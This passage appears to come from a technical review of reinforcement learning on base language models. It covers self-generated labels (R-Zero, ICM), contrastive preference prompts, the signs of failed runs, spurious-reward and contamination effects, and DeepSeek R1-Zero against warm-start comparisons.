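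In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the outside source is a search environment instead of an interpreter. A proposer writes questions for a search agent, and both rely on that environment for feedback.

### What a majority vote does to errors

For many questions, no code can be run to check the answer. A common substitute is to sample several answers from the model, treat the most frequent one as correct and reward the answers that match it.

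Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability $p$. With three independent votes, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p)$$

With three votes, a model that is right 60% of the time ($p=0.6$) produces about 65% correct labels, while one that is right 40% of the time ($p=0.4$) produces only about 35%. More votes widen the gap, to about 75% and 25% with eleven.

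Training the model on these voted labels can then reinforce the errors of a weak start. If each round of training made the model exactly as accurate as its latest labels, five rounds of three-way voting would raise accuracy from 60% to 97%, but would lower it from 40% to 3%. In both cases the model's answers would agree with each other more after each round, so the reward would rise just as steadily when the model was learning wrong answers.

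The formula applies to one question at a time. A model that always gets the same six out of ten questions right and the other four wrong also has 60% accuracy, but voting leaves its labels at 60%.

Majority voting works better on open-ended questions, because wrong answers may differ and split the vote. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time and a random draw settles three-way ties. Three votes give the right label 50% of the time if the wrong answers never coincide, but only 35% if they are always the same.

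### R-Zero and MM-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, build a whole training loop on such votes. (A different Huang led the analysis of reference-model resets.) The method makes two copies of one base model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them. The solver answers each question ten times. If a fraction $a$ of these answers match the most common one, the question earns

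$$1-2\left|a-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. Five matching answers out of ten earn the full reward of 1, seven earn 0.6 and ten earn nothing.

After this training, the challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the solver's ten answers match, and GRPO trains the solver towards the majority answer. The two models then begin another round. Low agreement can mean that a question is hard or that it makes no sense, so the filter removes some nonsensical questions along with those that are too easy or too hard. On Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the filter lowered the average on general reasoning tests from 31.2% to 26.7%.

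The main runs start from Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base, which are true base models. Two more start from OctoThinker models, which are Llama models with further pre-training. Average mathematics scores rose by two to three points on the OctoThinker models and by about five on Qwen3-8B-Base. With an untrained challenger, the 4B model still achieved about a third of its gain, so training on its own questions and votes helps somewhat.

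The gains did not last. The table shows the average percentage score on the mathematics tests after each round, in which the solver trains for 15 steps.

| Base model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and every model later declined, the largest one last. The majority labels became less accurate over the three rounds, with 79%, then 69%, then 63% matching GPT-4o's answers. The questions had also become harder. Voting still helped in the third round, when single answers were right only about half the time, but more than a third of the labels were wrong, so training often rewarded wrong answers. This is a plausible cause of the decline, though Huang, Yu and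 colleagues treat the instability as an open problem.

The loop may work better as preparation than as a complete training method. The 4B model scored 2.35 points higher when it was trained with R-Zero and then on human-labelled questions than when it was trained on the labelled questions alone.

*MM-Zero* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to questions about images. One copy of the model describes an image and writes an easy and a hard question about it. A second copy writes code to draw the image. A third answers the easy question, which tests whether the drawing fits the description, and then votes on the answer to the hard one. The paper says all three copies start from the same "base model", but the models it used, Qwen3-VL-Instruct and an SFT version of MiMo-VL-7B, had already been fine-tuned, so MM-Zero is not a cold start. Its gains also levelled off early, with the 8B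 model's average over ten visual benchmarks rising from 50.7 to 53.0 in the first 20 steps and to only 53.1 after 40.

### Getting a base model to judge

A base model's judgements are usually poor at first. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 base models to label statements as true or false. The models did no better than guessing when judging whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem was correct (about 48% accuracy) or which of two assistant responses was better (50%). They reached 60% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

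Much of a base model's difficulty with a task comes from the task's format. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few examples with randomly chosen labels in the prompt. This closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between accuracy with no examples and accuracy with many correctly labelled ones. A stray space at the end of a prompt can also cause errors. If "The capital of France is" ends with a space, a Llama model predicts a number, because in its training text the space before a word is normally part of that word's token.

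Wen and colleagues' method, Internal Coherence Maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that make sense together. It scores a labelled set $D$ as

$$U(D)=\alpha\sum_i\log P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,D_{-i})-I(D)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of statement $x_i$, and $D_{-i}$ is the rest of the labelled set, which goes into the prompt. The first term is high when the base model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. Without this term, giving every statement the same label can score well, and this almost always happened on the comparisons of assistant responses. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 50.

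The search begins with eight statements and random labels. At each step, it picks another statement, gives it the label that the model finds most likely given the others, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if $U$ rises, and sometimes even if $U$ falls, to avoid getting stuck early. It accepts a drop of 5 about 61% of the time at the first step but only 2% after a thousand steps.

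The base model then trains on the finished labels. The table compares its accuracy on new statements with its accuracy when trained on labels from other sources. The reference labels are correct answers in the first two rows and crowdworkers' preferences in the third.

| Task | Reference labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
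| Comparing assistant responses | 65.5 | 68.0 | 65.2 |

These are impressive results for a method with no outside labels, but the TruthfulQA score overstates the method's performance. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that the contradiction rule for that dataset uses the correct labels to decide which answers must agree.

This training produces only a judge, so to get an assistant, Wen and colleagues used ICM to label 6,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on them and had it label the rest of a set of nearly 400,000. They then trained a final reward model on all these labels and used it for reinforcement learning. This was a cold start because the assistant was trained from the base model of Claude 3.5 Haiku, as Wen, Ankner and colleagues also state in a blog post, *Unsupervised Elicitation*. Another of Anthropic's reward models preferred it in 60% of comparisons with an assistant whose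 reward model had been trained on human labels. In a later version of the experiment, with Claude 4 Sonnet, the two assistants were level on average, but the one without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

However, only the labels were free of human input. The response pairs came from data Anthropic had collected to train its released model, so a developer starting with just a base model would need another source of pairs.

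### When the labels agree on the wrong thing

Labels can be coherent but wrong. Wen and colleagues showed this with pairs of poems, defining the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because the base model doesn't associate good poetry with the sun.

A more worrying case is when the model finds a coherent pattern other than the one the developer wanted. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several less computationally demanding methods on pretrained Llama 3.1 models. One dataset contained political statements that a model could sort by either truth or political leaning. Most methods did well when the model was prompted to judge leaning and badly when it was prompted to judge truth, because leaning was the more prominent feature to the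 model. Other tests used training sets with almost no examples of one label, or mixed in questions that have no true answer. No method performed reliably on any of these tests, and combining methods helped only partly.

Labels can also get worse during the process. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published ICM code on the comparisons of assistant responses, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled 256 examples. They also tested simpler methods that repeatedly relabel the data with the latest model. With about 2,000 training examples, these methods did nearly as well as training on correct labels. With about 30,000, training on correct labels gained roughly another 10 points. The simpler methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Assigning the labels once at the start and leaving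 them unchanged prevented this fall, but the extra data still did not help.

Without correct labels, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Those who can get a few hundred would benefit from keeping them out of training and using them to decide when to stop.

### Preference pairs from contrasting prompts

A model can also provide a preference without stating a judgement. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, put each question to a model twice, first telling it that it follows strict ethical guidelines and then that it can generate any content regardless of ethics. The two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, form a preference pair.

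The first answer isn't always the better one, so the method also scores each pair. With $q$ for the question, $c_+$ for the ethical prompt and $c_-$ for the other, the score is

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(a_1\mid c_+,q)}{\pi(a_1\mid c_-,q)}-\log\frac{\pi(a_2\mid c_+,q)}{\pi(a_2\mid c_-,q)}$$

Suppose $a_1$ has a log-probability of −40 under the ethical prompt and −44 under the other, while $a_2$ has −60 and −57. The first answer scores 4 and the second −3, so $R$ is 7. The method compares each answer only with itself under the two prompts, so $a_2$ isn't penalized for being less likely, perhaps because it is longer. DPO then trains on the pairs with an extra term that requires a wider gap where $R$ is larger, up to a limit.

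A separate model rated the harmfulness of the answers, with lower scores meaning less harm. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model scored 6.28 before this training and 1.92 after it. Training on the same model's written verdicts about which answer was better only lowered the score to 6.12. A small model's probabilities can therefore hold much information that its written verdicts lack. GPT-4 also preferred the prompt-contrast model to one trained with DPO on human preferences, by 45% to 34%, with the rest tied.

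But Liu, Bai and colleagues had already fine-tuned their Llama 2 models on instructions, so this was a warm start. The method depends on the two prompts producing different behaviour. A base model may continue either prompt without answering, and comparing the two outputs then provides little signal about harm.

### Why some methods keep a supervised stage

Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022, uses a model's judgements but begins with SFT. An assistant that already follows instructions answers harmful requests, criticises its answers against a written principle and revises them. A pretrained model then learns to imitate the revisions. After this supervised stage, a model compares pairs of responses against the principles to supply the preferences for reinforcement learning. The supervised stage improves coverage by moving the model's responses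 close to the desired kind in advance, so that reinforcement learning needs less exploration and less time.

Wen and colleagues suggest that ICM could take over the comparisons in this method by labelling which response follows a principle better. They would still want people to check that the model interprets the principles as intended. The original reason for the supervised stage would remain even with better labels, because a base model must still produce some acceptable responses before training on the labels can reinforce them.

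Self-rewarding methods, in which one model writes responses and also grades them, keep a supervised first stage partly to make the model a better judge. *Just Say What You Want* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied an earlier self-rewarding method to Mistral-7B, which gave about 80% of roughly 60,000 responses a score of 4 out of 5. At that rate, two responses picked at random would both get a 4 about 64% of the time, and DPO can't learn from a tie because it needs one response to be preferred over the other.

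Xu and colleagues avoid grading by asking the model for one response that deserves 10 out of 10 and another that deserves less. The lower target rises from 3 to 5 to 9 over three rounds, so the pairs become harder to tell apart. The researchers still begin with SFT and then DPO on an existing preference dataset. They found that this increased the gains, probably because a model that has learned from some preferences is better at writing good and bad responses on request.

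A developer who hopes to do without seed data can first test the base model as a judge on a few hundred pairs of responses for which people's preferences are known. If the model mostly returns ties, or agrees with people little more than half the time, its judgements aren't ready to serve as a reward.

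## Failed runs and false gains: signs and repairs

A base model can pass a readiness test and still learn nothing from the run that follows. Its test scores can also rise without any learning, because it had already seen the answers or because training only undid the harm of a bad template. The reward curve alone rarely shows which has happened, but a few other measurements can, and most take little compute.

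Many of the best-documented failures, including the driving and process-model cases below, started from models that could already follow instructions, so they apply to a true cold start only by analogy. The search failures in *ACLArena* and the numerical collapse in *Ring-Zero* occurred in models with no SFT.

### The reward curve flattens early

*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to judge driving. The model chooses which of seven rules should apply to a scene, such as keeping to the lane or making progress. A program then scores two possible paths for the car by the chosen rules, and the model gets a reward of 1 if the path that people preferred scores higher. Reinforcement learning on the off-the-shelf model raised accuracy from 56.38% to 56.50%. After supervised fine-tuning on which rules to apply, the same training raised accuracy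 from 58.82% to 80.63%.

The two runs started less than three points apart, so rare success can't explain the difference. A model that earns the reward 56% of the time should give GRPO plenty of groups with mixed results, if its eight samples for a scene differ. The final score of 56.50% suggests that they didn't, since a standard driving metric that applies its rules to every scene gets exactly the same score on this test. If the model had settled on calling every rule, all eight samples would have earned the same reward, and GRPO would have had no differences to learn from. This is an inference from two matching numbers, but it fits what SFT added. The SFT examples taught the model to leave out rules that a scene made irrelevant, such as lane keeping when the car has to pass an obstacle, which gave reinforcement learning different choices to compare.

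The share of groups with mixed rewards and the number of different responses in each group help confirm the cause of a flat curve. If the responses differ but all fail, the run needs easier questions or seed data. If they are nearly identical, drawing more of them won't help, and the developer needs a higher temperature or examples that show the alternatives. Verma's *What Broke & Why* also recommends checking the program that extracts answers when the reward is stuck at zero, since it may be rejecting correct answers.

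If only some groups are uninformative, the system can replace them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes "active sampling", which keeps drawing new prompts until every response in the batch has a non-zero advantage. With this method, the training loss varied much less from step to step. Active sampling can't fix a run in which no prompt produces mixed results.

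### Every response is poor and the ranking is noise

A group can have different rewards and still provide no useful training signal. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams in a standard notation. A program scored each diagram from 0 to 1 on syntax (obeying the notation's rules), readability and resemblance to a reference diagram. The reward was the average of the three scores, or −1 for an unusable diagram. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ended with a syntax score of 0.664 when it went straight to reinforcement learning, and 0.926 when it first had SFT on diagrams.

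Rombach and colleagues explain that without SFT the sampled diagrams were uniformly poor, so ranking them against one another gave only noise. Group-relative training makes this worse because it divides each reward's distance from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If four diagrams earn 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, the best gets an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. Four diagrams that earn 0.699, 0.700, 0.700 and 0.701 get the same advantages, so a difference of 0.001 pushes the weights as hard as a difference of 0.2.

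The share of informative groups would look excellent in such a run. A better check is the spread of rewards within each group before the division. If the spread is tiny, someone can read the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from about twenty groups. If they can't tell which is better, the ranking is probably noise. Dropping the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would at least keep trivial differences from having large effects. A warm start can help more by making some responses clearly better than others.

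The study gives weaker evidence for a warm start than the gap between 0.664 and 0.926 suggests. It ran six versions of the reward from the same Llama starting point. One ended with a syntax score of 0.664, and the other five scored between 0.769 and 0.867. The best of them, which gave extra weight to resemblance, produced 93 usable diagrams for 105 test descriptions and nearly matched the best warm-started run on readability and resemblance. One of the six warm-started runs also collapsed, to 0.662. Without SFT, two programs that computed the same average reward gave 0.664 and 0.839. Because each setting was run only once, some of these collapses may be bad luck, so it makes sense to repeat a failed run with a new random seed before collecting seed data. For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, SFT made no significant difference to syntax and slightly lowered resemblance.

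### Valid format falls and truncation rises

*ACLArena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a failure in a real cold start. The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base on several tasks, including answering questions with a search engine. To search, the model has to write the tool's name and arguments as a structured object inside special tags. It then reads the passages that come back and either searches again or answers. When the team ran reinforcement learning on this task without SFT, the share of responses in a valid format fell, and more and more responses ran into the length limit.

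The same base model did well from a cold start on tasks without tools. Its score on AIME 2026 rose from 6.46% to 25.83% after mathematics training, and its score on IF-Eval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 46.0% to 86.2% after training on such instructions. The obstacle was therefore specific to the search task. Wang and colleagues say the base model had not learned to make the tool calls used in that task.

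Training made the format worse, possibly because a model can sometimes answer from memory. If a response with a broken search call still ends in the right answer and earns a reward, training makes the broken call more likely along with the right answer.

To confirm this kind of failure, a developer can plot the shares of valid tool calls, truncated responses and correct answers separately, then sort the invalid calls by type. If most have the same small error, a clearer template or a more tolerant parser may be enough. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on filtered examples of successful searches before reinforcement learning. The base model scored 13.3% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and 49.9% after this training.

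These signs can also appear after SFT. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took a model that had forgotten how to search and trained it to match the token probabilities of an earlier version that could. Truncation reached 100% and valid responses fell to zero, even though both models had been through SFT for search. The earlier version gave very low probabilities to the tokens the newer model used to end its responses, so the newer model learned not to stop. So it is worth checking how the training signal affects these tokens before blaming the starting model.

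### One answer for every question

Loss of diversity can look like stability in the scores. When Rombach and colleagues removed the −1 penalty for unusable diagrams, the warm-started Qwen model began to draw essentially the same small diagram for every business process. Its syntax scores barely varied (mean 0.750, standard deviation 0.002), and its average readability score was high, at 0.964, because the diagrams were so simple.

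Repeating one diagram wasn't the best way to earn the reward. Counting unusable diagrams as 0, the repeated diagram earned about 0.75 on the test descriptions, while the model trained with the penalty would have earned about 0.76. The model trained without the penalty had settled on one acceptable answer and stopped trying others. Rombach and colleagues suggest that the penalty preserved variety because different processes need different diagrams to be valid. But the repeated diagram was usable for 104 of the 105 descriptions, so a penalty on unusable ones would hardly have discouraged it by the end of training. The penalty may have mattered earlier, or the two runs may have diverged by chance.

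The usual measure of diversity during training is entropy, which for each next token is

$$H=-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability of token $v$. It is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. Wang and colleagues found that between 92% and 95% of the tokens in their mathematics-trained model's responses had an entropy below 0.5. The few uncertain positions, where the model chooses between approaches, changed most in later training. Tracking the share of uncertain positions can therefore be more informative than the average entropy alone.

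A model that is getting better at a task should become more certain, so falling entropy alone doesn't show that a run has failed. The developer also needs to measure pass@k. If first-try accuracy rises while pass@32 falls below the base model's, training is discarding solutions the model used to find. Comparing responses to *different* prompts also helps, because it makes the repeated diagram obvious.

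Repairs include a higher temperature, a higher upper clipping limit and a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but it is easy to overcorrect. In Verma's account of a search agent that began as an instruction-tuned model, entropy collapsed at step 30 of one run, then exploded in the next two versions. Raising the upper clipping limit wasn't enough by itself. The fifth version used Clip-Cov, which withholds updates from a small share of the tokens that do most to reduce entropy, and its entropy swings gradually shrank.

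### Numerical instability

A run that has improved for hundreds of steps can collapse suddenly when the generating and training programs assign different probabilities to the same tokens, as in the uncorrected *Ring-Zero* run. A developer can test for this before changing any weights by computing the probability of every token in the same responses with both programs. The ratio of the two probabilities should be 1 for every token, and the largest ratio matters more than the average.

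Suppose the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the training program gives it 2%, so the ratio is 20. If the response did well, GRPO's clipping discards the update for that token. If the response did badly, the clipping does not apply, and the token gets twenty times the normal push downwards. Wang and colleagues use a method called group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which replaces the separate ratios with one for the whole response:

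$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

In a 1,000-token response where the programs agree on every other token, the faulty token now raises the ratio only to about 1.003. GSPO makes the update less sensitive to the error but doesn't remove it, so higher precision is still worthwhile.

Verma adds two situations to watch. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their components, and a small rounding difference can change which ones are used and so greatly alter the probabilities. Storing weights at lower precision to speed up generation can cause the same problem. After lowering the precision, the developer should compare the new probabilities with those from the full-precision version.

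### When random rewards work

Researchers have found that "spurious rewards", which have little or no connection with correctness, can raise some models' test scores almost as much as correct rewards. A rising score therefore does not prove that the model is learning from the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checkers, gives the best-known figures. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025.

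With random rewards, every response has the same chance of being rewarded, so the increases and decreases in its probability should cancel on average. One proposed explanation for the gains is that clipping upsets this balance. Clipping usually stops rewarding further increases once a token's probability has risen by 20% of its earlier value. A rare token soon reaches that limit, but a token at 85% never can, because 20% more would be 102%. Training would then favour whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of program code, which helps it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation, finding the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal and treating reduced entropy as the main effect of clipping. It argues that random rewards do less damage to a strong model because fewer of the responses they reward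 by accident are wrong.

Another explanation is that the model saw the test questions and answers before reinforcement learning (contamination). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the comparison and found that even rewards for matching a wrong majority answer raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. According to *Checking the Checkers*, that model could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a fresh benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. These results are strong evidence that Qwen had seen many of the questions, though not that all of the gain came from recalling answers.

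Part of the base model's gain from random rewards probably came from undoing the harm done by Qwen's own chat template. *Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that this template lowers the base model's starting score. The instruction-tuned version gained very little from random rewards, as expected if it already handled the template well.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. For these tests, it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes its conclusion, because repairing the template would also turn wrong answers into right ones.

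### Random gains without contamination

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, weaken the case for treating gains from random rewards as a sign of contamination. They trained checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic word problems that it could not have memorised. For the checkpoint at the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3. For the checkpoint after the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%.

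The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four of them reached between 59.0% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. Selecting the best of several such runs by test score would also reintroduce information from the correct answers, since the score depends on them.

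A further experiment suggests that the successful runs made the model's existing abilities easier to use. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer on a marked line. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy never went above 23%. A model cannot learn arithmetic from random tokens and random rewards, so the gain must have come from abilities it already had, perhaps because training made it follow the requested layout more reliably. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

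A random-reward control measures how much a model can gain without being told which answers are right, but it doesn't identify the reason. It needs several seeds and the same template, questions and number of steps as the main run. To test for contamination, the developer can ask the model to complete truncated test questions and can evaluate it on problems published after its training data ended.

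A real gain on one task can come with a loss on another. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base to follow precise instructions, its instruction score nearly doubled, but its AIME 2026 score fell from 6.46% to zero. The model may have lost some mathematical ability, or it may only have stopped giving answers that the grader could read. Either way, the run would have looked like a complete success from the instruction score alone.

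### Olmo 3 RL-Zero as a baseline

Contamination is hard to rule out when a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero partly to solve this problem. They released the 7-billion-parameter base model's training text, its intermediate checkpoints and the reinforcement learning data, so other researchers can search for leaked questions or test how changing the mid-training mixture affects the results. The runs also skip SFT, so researchers don't have to separate its effects from those of reinforcement learning.

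The runs cover mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat and a mixture of all four. For mathematics, the team combined four public collections and removed near-duplicates and questions that overlapped with the pre-training or evaluation data. They also removed questions that the base model solved in all eight tries, which left about 13,300. Plain prompts worked much better than templates with "think" tags, because the mid-training data contained little special formatting. The team wrote a simple prompt for each domain and chose it by the base model's pass@k, so less of the later gain could come from repairing a bad template.

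Rewards rose in every domain. In the mathematics run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose quickly for the first couple of hundred steps, then more slowly. Pass@32 also improved, so training had not merely made the model more reliable by making its answers less varied. The model's starting and final scores were close to those of an earlier DAPO run on Qwen2.5-32B, a model more than four times as large that was trained for about ten times as many steps. The mixed run improved in all its domains but did worse in each than a run trained on that domain alone.

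Ettinger and colleagues also compared two early versions of the base model with different mid-training. The version with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions, backtrack or check its work. The cause lay in the base model, but an operator who saw only the flat length curve might have blamed the algorithm.

As a control, the Olmo 3 team trained the model with random rewards and found no improvement on any benchmark, which they take as evidence that their filtering worked. This result is reassuring but can't prove that a benchmark is clean, because Mao and colleagues found that random rewards often have little effect. Mao and colleagues also report large gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic, starting from some later mid-training checkpoints of Olmo 3. The two results are compatible because the tasks and prompts differ, but they show that the outcome of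 this control depends on more than contamination. Searching the published data is a more direct test, but it is possible only for a documented model.

Mid-training for the Olmo 3 base model included instructions and reasoning traces by design. The model is therefore a good baseline for comparing methods, but its results don't show how a model trained only on ordinary text would respond.

### Signs, measurements and repairs

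| Sign | What to measure | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Reward flat from the start | Share of groups with mixed rewards; number of different responses per group | Fix the answer extractor; use easier questions; if responses are identical, raise the temperature or add seed data |
| Rewards differ but output stays poor | Spread of rewards before normalisation; a reader's comparison of the best and worst responses | Repeat with a new seed; drop the division by the standard deviation; add seed data |
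| Valid format falls, truncation rises | Valid calls, truncated responses and correct answers, each plotted separately | Simplify the template or parser; check end markers; use SFT on successful tool calls |
| Responses become alike | Share of uncertain tokens; pass@k against the base model; similarity across prompts | Raise the temperature or upper clipping limit; reconsider the reward |
| Sudden collapse after steady progress | Largest ratio between the training and generating programs' token probabilities | Correct the ratio; raise numerical precision; use a sequence-level ratio |
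| Random rewards also raise the score | Several control runs; completion of truncated test questions; accuracy on newer problems | Change the benchmark; report the gain over the control |
| Large gain from a very low start | Base model's score with its best template and opening | Recalculate the gain from that score |
| Target score rises, other scores fall | A fixed set of unrelated tests, with a sample of responses to read | Check the grader; mix in other tasks; stop earlier |

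## Cold and warm starts compared

Even if a cold start avoids all of these failures, a short round of SFT beforehand might have produced a better model. The ideal test would train one base model both ways, on the same questions and with the same total budget, and would account for the cost of the SFT examples. None of the comparisons below does all of this. The starting model matters most in interpreting them, because results from instruction-tuned models are weak evidence about a true base model.

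### DeepSeek's two runs from one base model

DeepSeek trained the same base model both ways. R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning, which gave a checkpoint called Dev1. It then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, which gave Dev2. The released R1 came later, after SFT on about 800,000 examples and another round of reinforcement learning that included preference rewards, so Dev2 is the checkpoint to compare with R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

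| Test | R1-Zero (cold start) | Dev1 (SFT only) | Dev2 (SFT, then reinforcement learning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 |
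| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 |
| IF-Eval (precise instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 |

The cold start did better on competition mathematics and science, and the warm start did better on programming, academic knowledge, following instructions and chat. The AIME gap is about one problem in thirty, which is too small to support a conclusion. The 14-point gap on CNMO, a Chinese competition, is stronger evidence, although a single competition is also a small test.

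The Dev1 column shows the effect of the examples before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's run began at 15.6% on AIME, so the examples alone took the base model about 70% of the way to R1-Zero's final score. They also account for nearly all of Dev2's advantage in following instructions, since reinforcement learning added only 0.3 points on IF-Eval. In programming, the model was already ahead of R1-Zero after SFT, and reinforcement learning widened the lead. The examples may also have lowered performance on SimpleQA, where Dev1 scored 12.5 points below R1-Zero and reinforcement learning recovered most of the difference. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small seed set.

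DeepSeek built that seed set from the responses of R1-Zero, its cold-start model. It kept responses with correct answers and a readable format, had its DeepSeek-V3 model rewrite them, and had people edit and check the results. Dev1's 59% on AIME therefore comes partly from R1-Zero's skill, passed on through these examples. A developer without such a model would have needed another source of long worked reasoning.

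The costs are hard to compare for the same reason. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU hours (512 chips for 198 hours). DeepSeek reports 41,000 hours for training R1 and 5,000 for creating its SFT data, but gives no separate figure for Dev2. At the company's assumed rate of $2 an hour, R1-Zero cost $202,000 and R1 cost $92,000. Dev2 therefore used less than half as much compute as R1-Zero, but it depended on examples that would not have existed without R1-Zero. In total, DeepSeek used 147,000 hours to produce R1. A developer who can sample from an existing reasoning model would pay only the $92,000.

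The two runs also differed in their settings. R1-Zero gained accuracy when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in training, whereas Dev2 kept the original limit throughout. Dev2's reward included a term for reasoning in the language of the question, but this probably doesn't explain its lower mathematics scores. In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the term slightly lowered coding performance and left mathematics about the same.

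So R1-Zero's lead in mathematics could come from more training and longer responses. DeepSeek's view that example solutions limit exploration may still be right, but these scores support it only weakly. They are better evidence that reinforcement learning on reasoning questions did little to teach either model to follow precise instructions, while a few thousand examples helped a lot.

### Starting reinforcement learning early in pre-training

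Smaller models make a more controlled test practical. For *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, a Harvard team pre-trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. It then trained the checkpoints in three ways: reinforcement learning alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. All three used the same questions. For SFT, the team randomly picked one worked solution per question from a larger set. Every run continued until it stopped improving.

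On GSM8K's grade-school problems, the cold start worked early in pre-training. After 4 billion tokens, 8% of the way through, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning alone beat SFT alone and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even though SFT used a worked solution to every training question and the cold start used none after pre-training. All three methods scored about the same on pass@8 and pass@32.

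Pre-training had prepared the model unusually well, though. A fifth of the text was mathematics, and the web portion included FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. The checkpoints still could not reliably answer a question without examples, so the team tested them with eight worked examples in the prompt, but tested the trained models with none.

Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, reinforcement learning worked on only some random seeds, and the scores the team reports for this period come from those seeds. A run at that stage can therefore reach 18%, but a developer should not expect that from one attempt. In one failed run, the reward on held-out questions never got past about 10%, the amount given for correct format alone. The failure was not visible in the training reward, whose curve looked almost the same as in a successful run. By 10 billion tokens, these failures had stopped.

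Results were weaker on MATH's competition problems. Reinforcement learning still improved the 1-billion-parameter checkpoints, but they stayed behind checkpoints that had SFT first. Pre-training a 4-billion-parameter model on the same text gave higher scores before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain from reinforcement learning was no larger and the gap to the warm start remained. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the smaller model's pre-training worked much better. The cold start then matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

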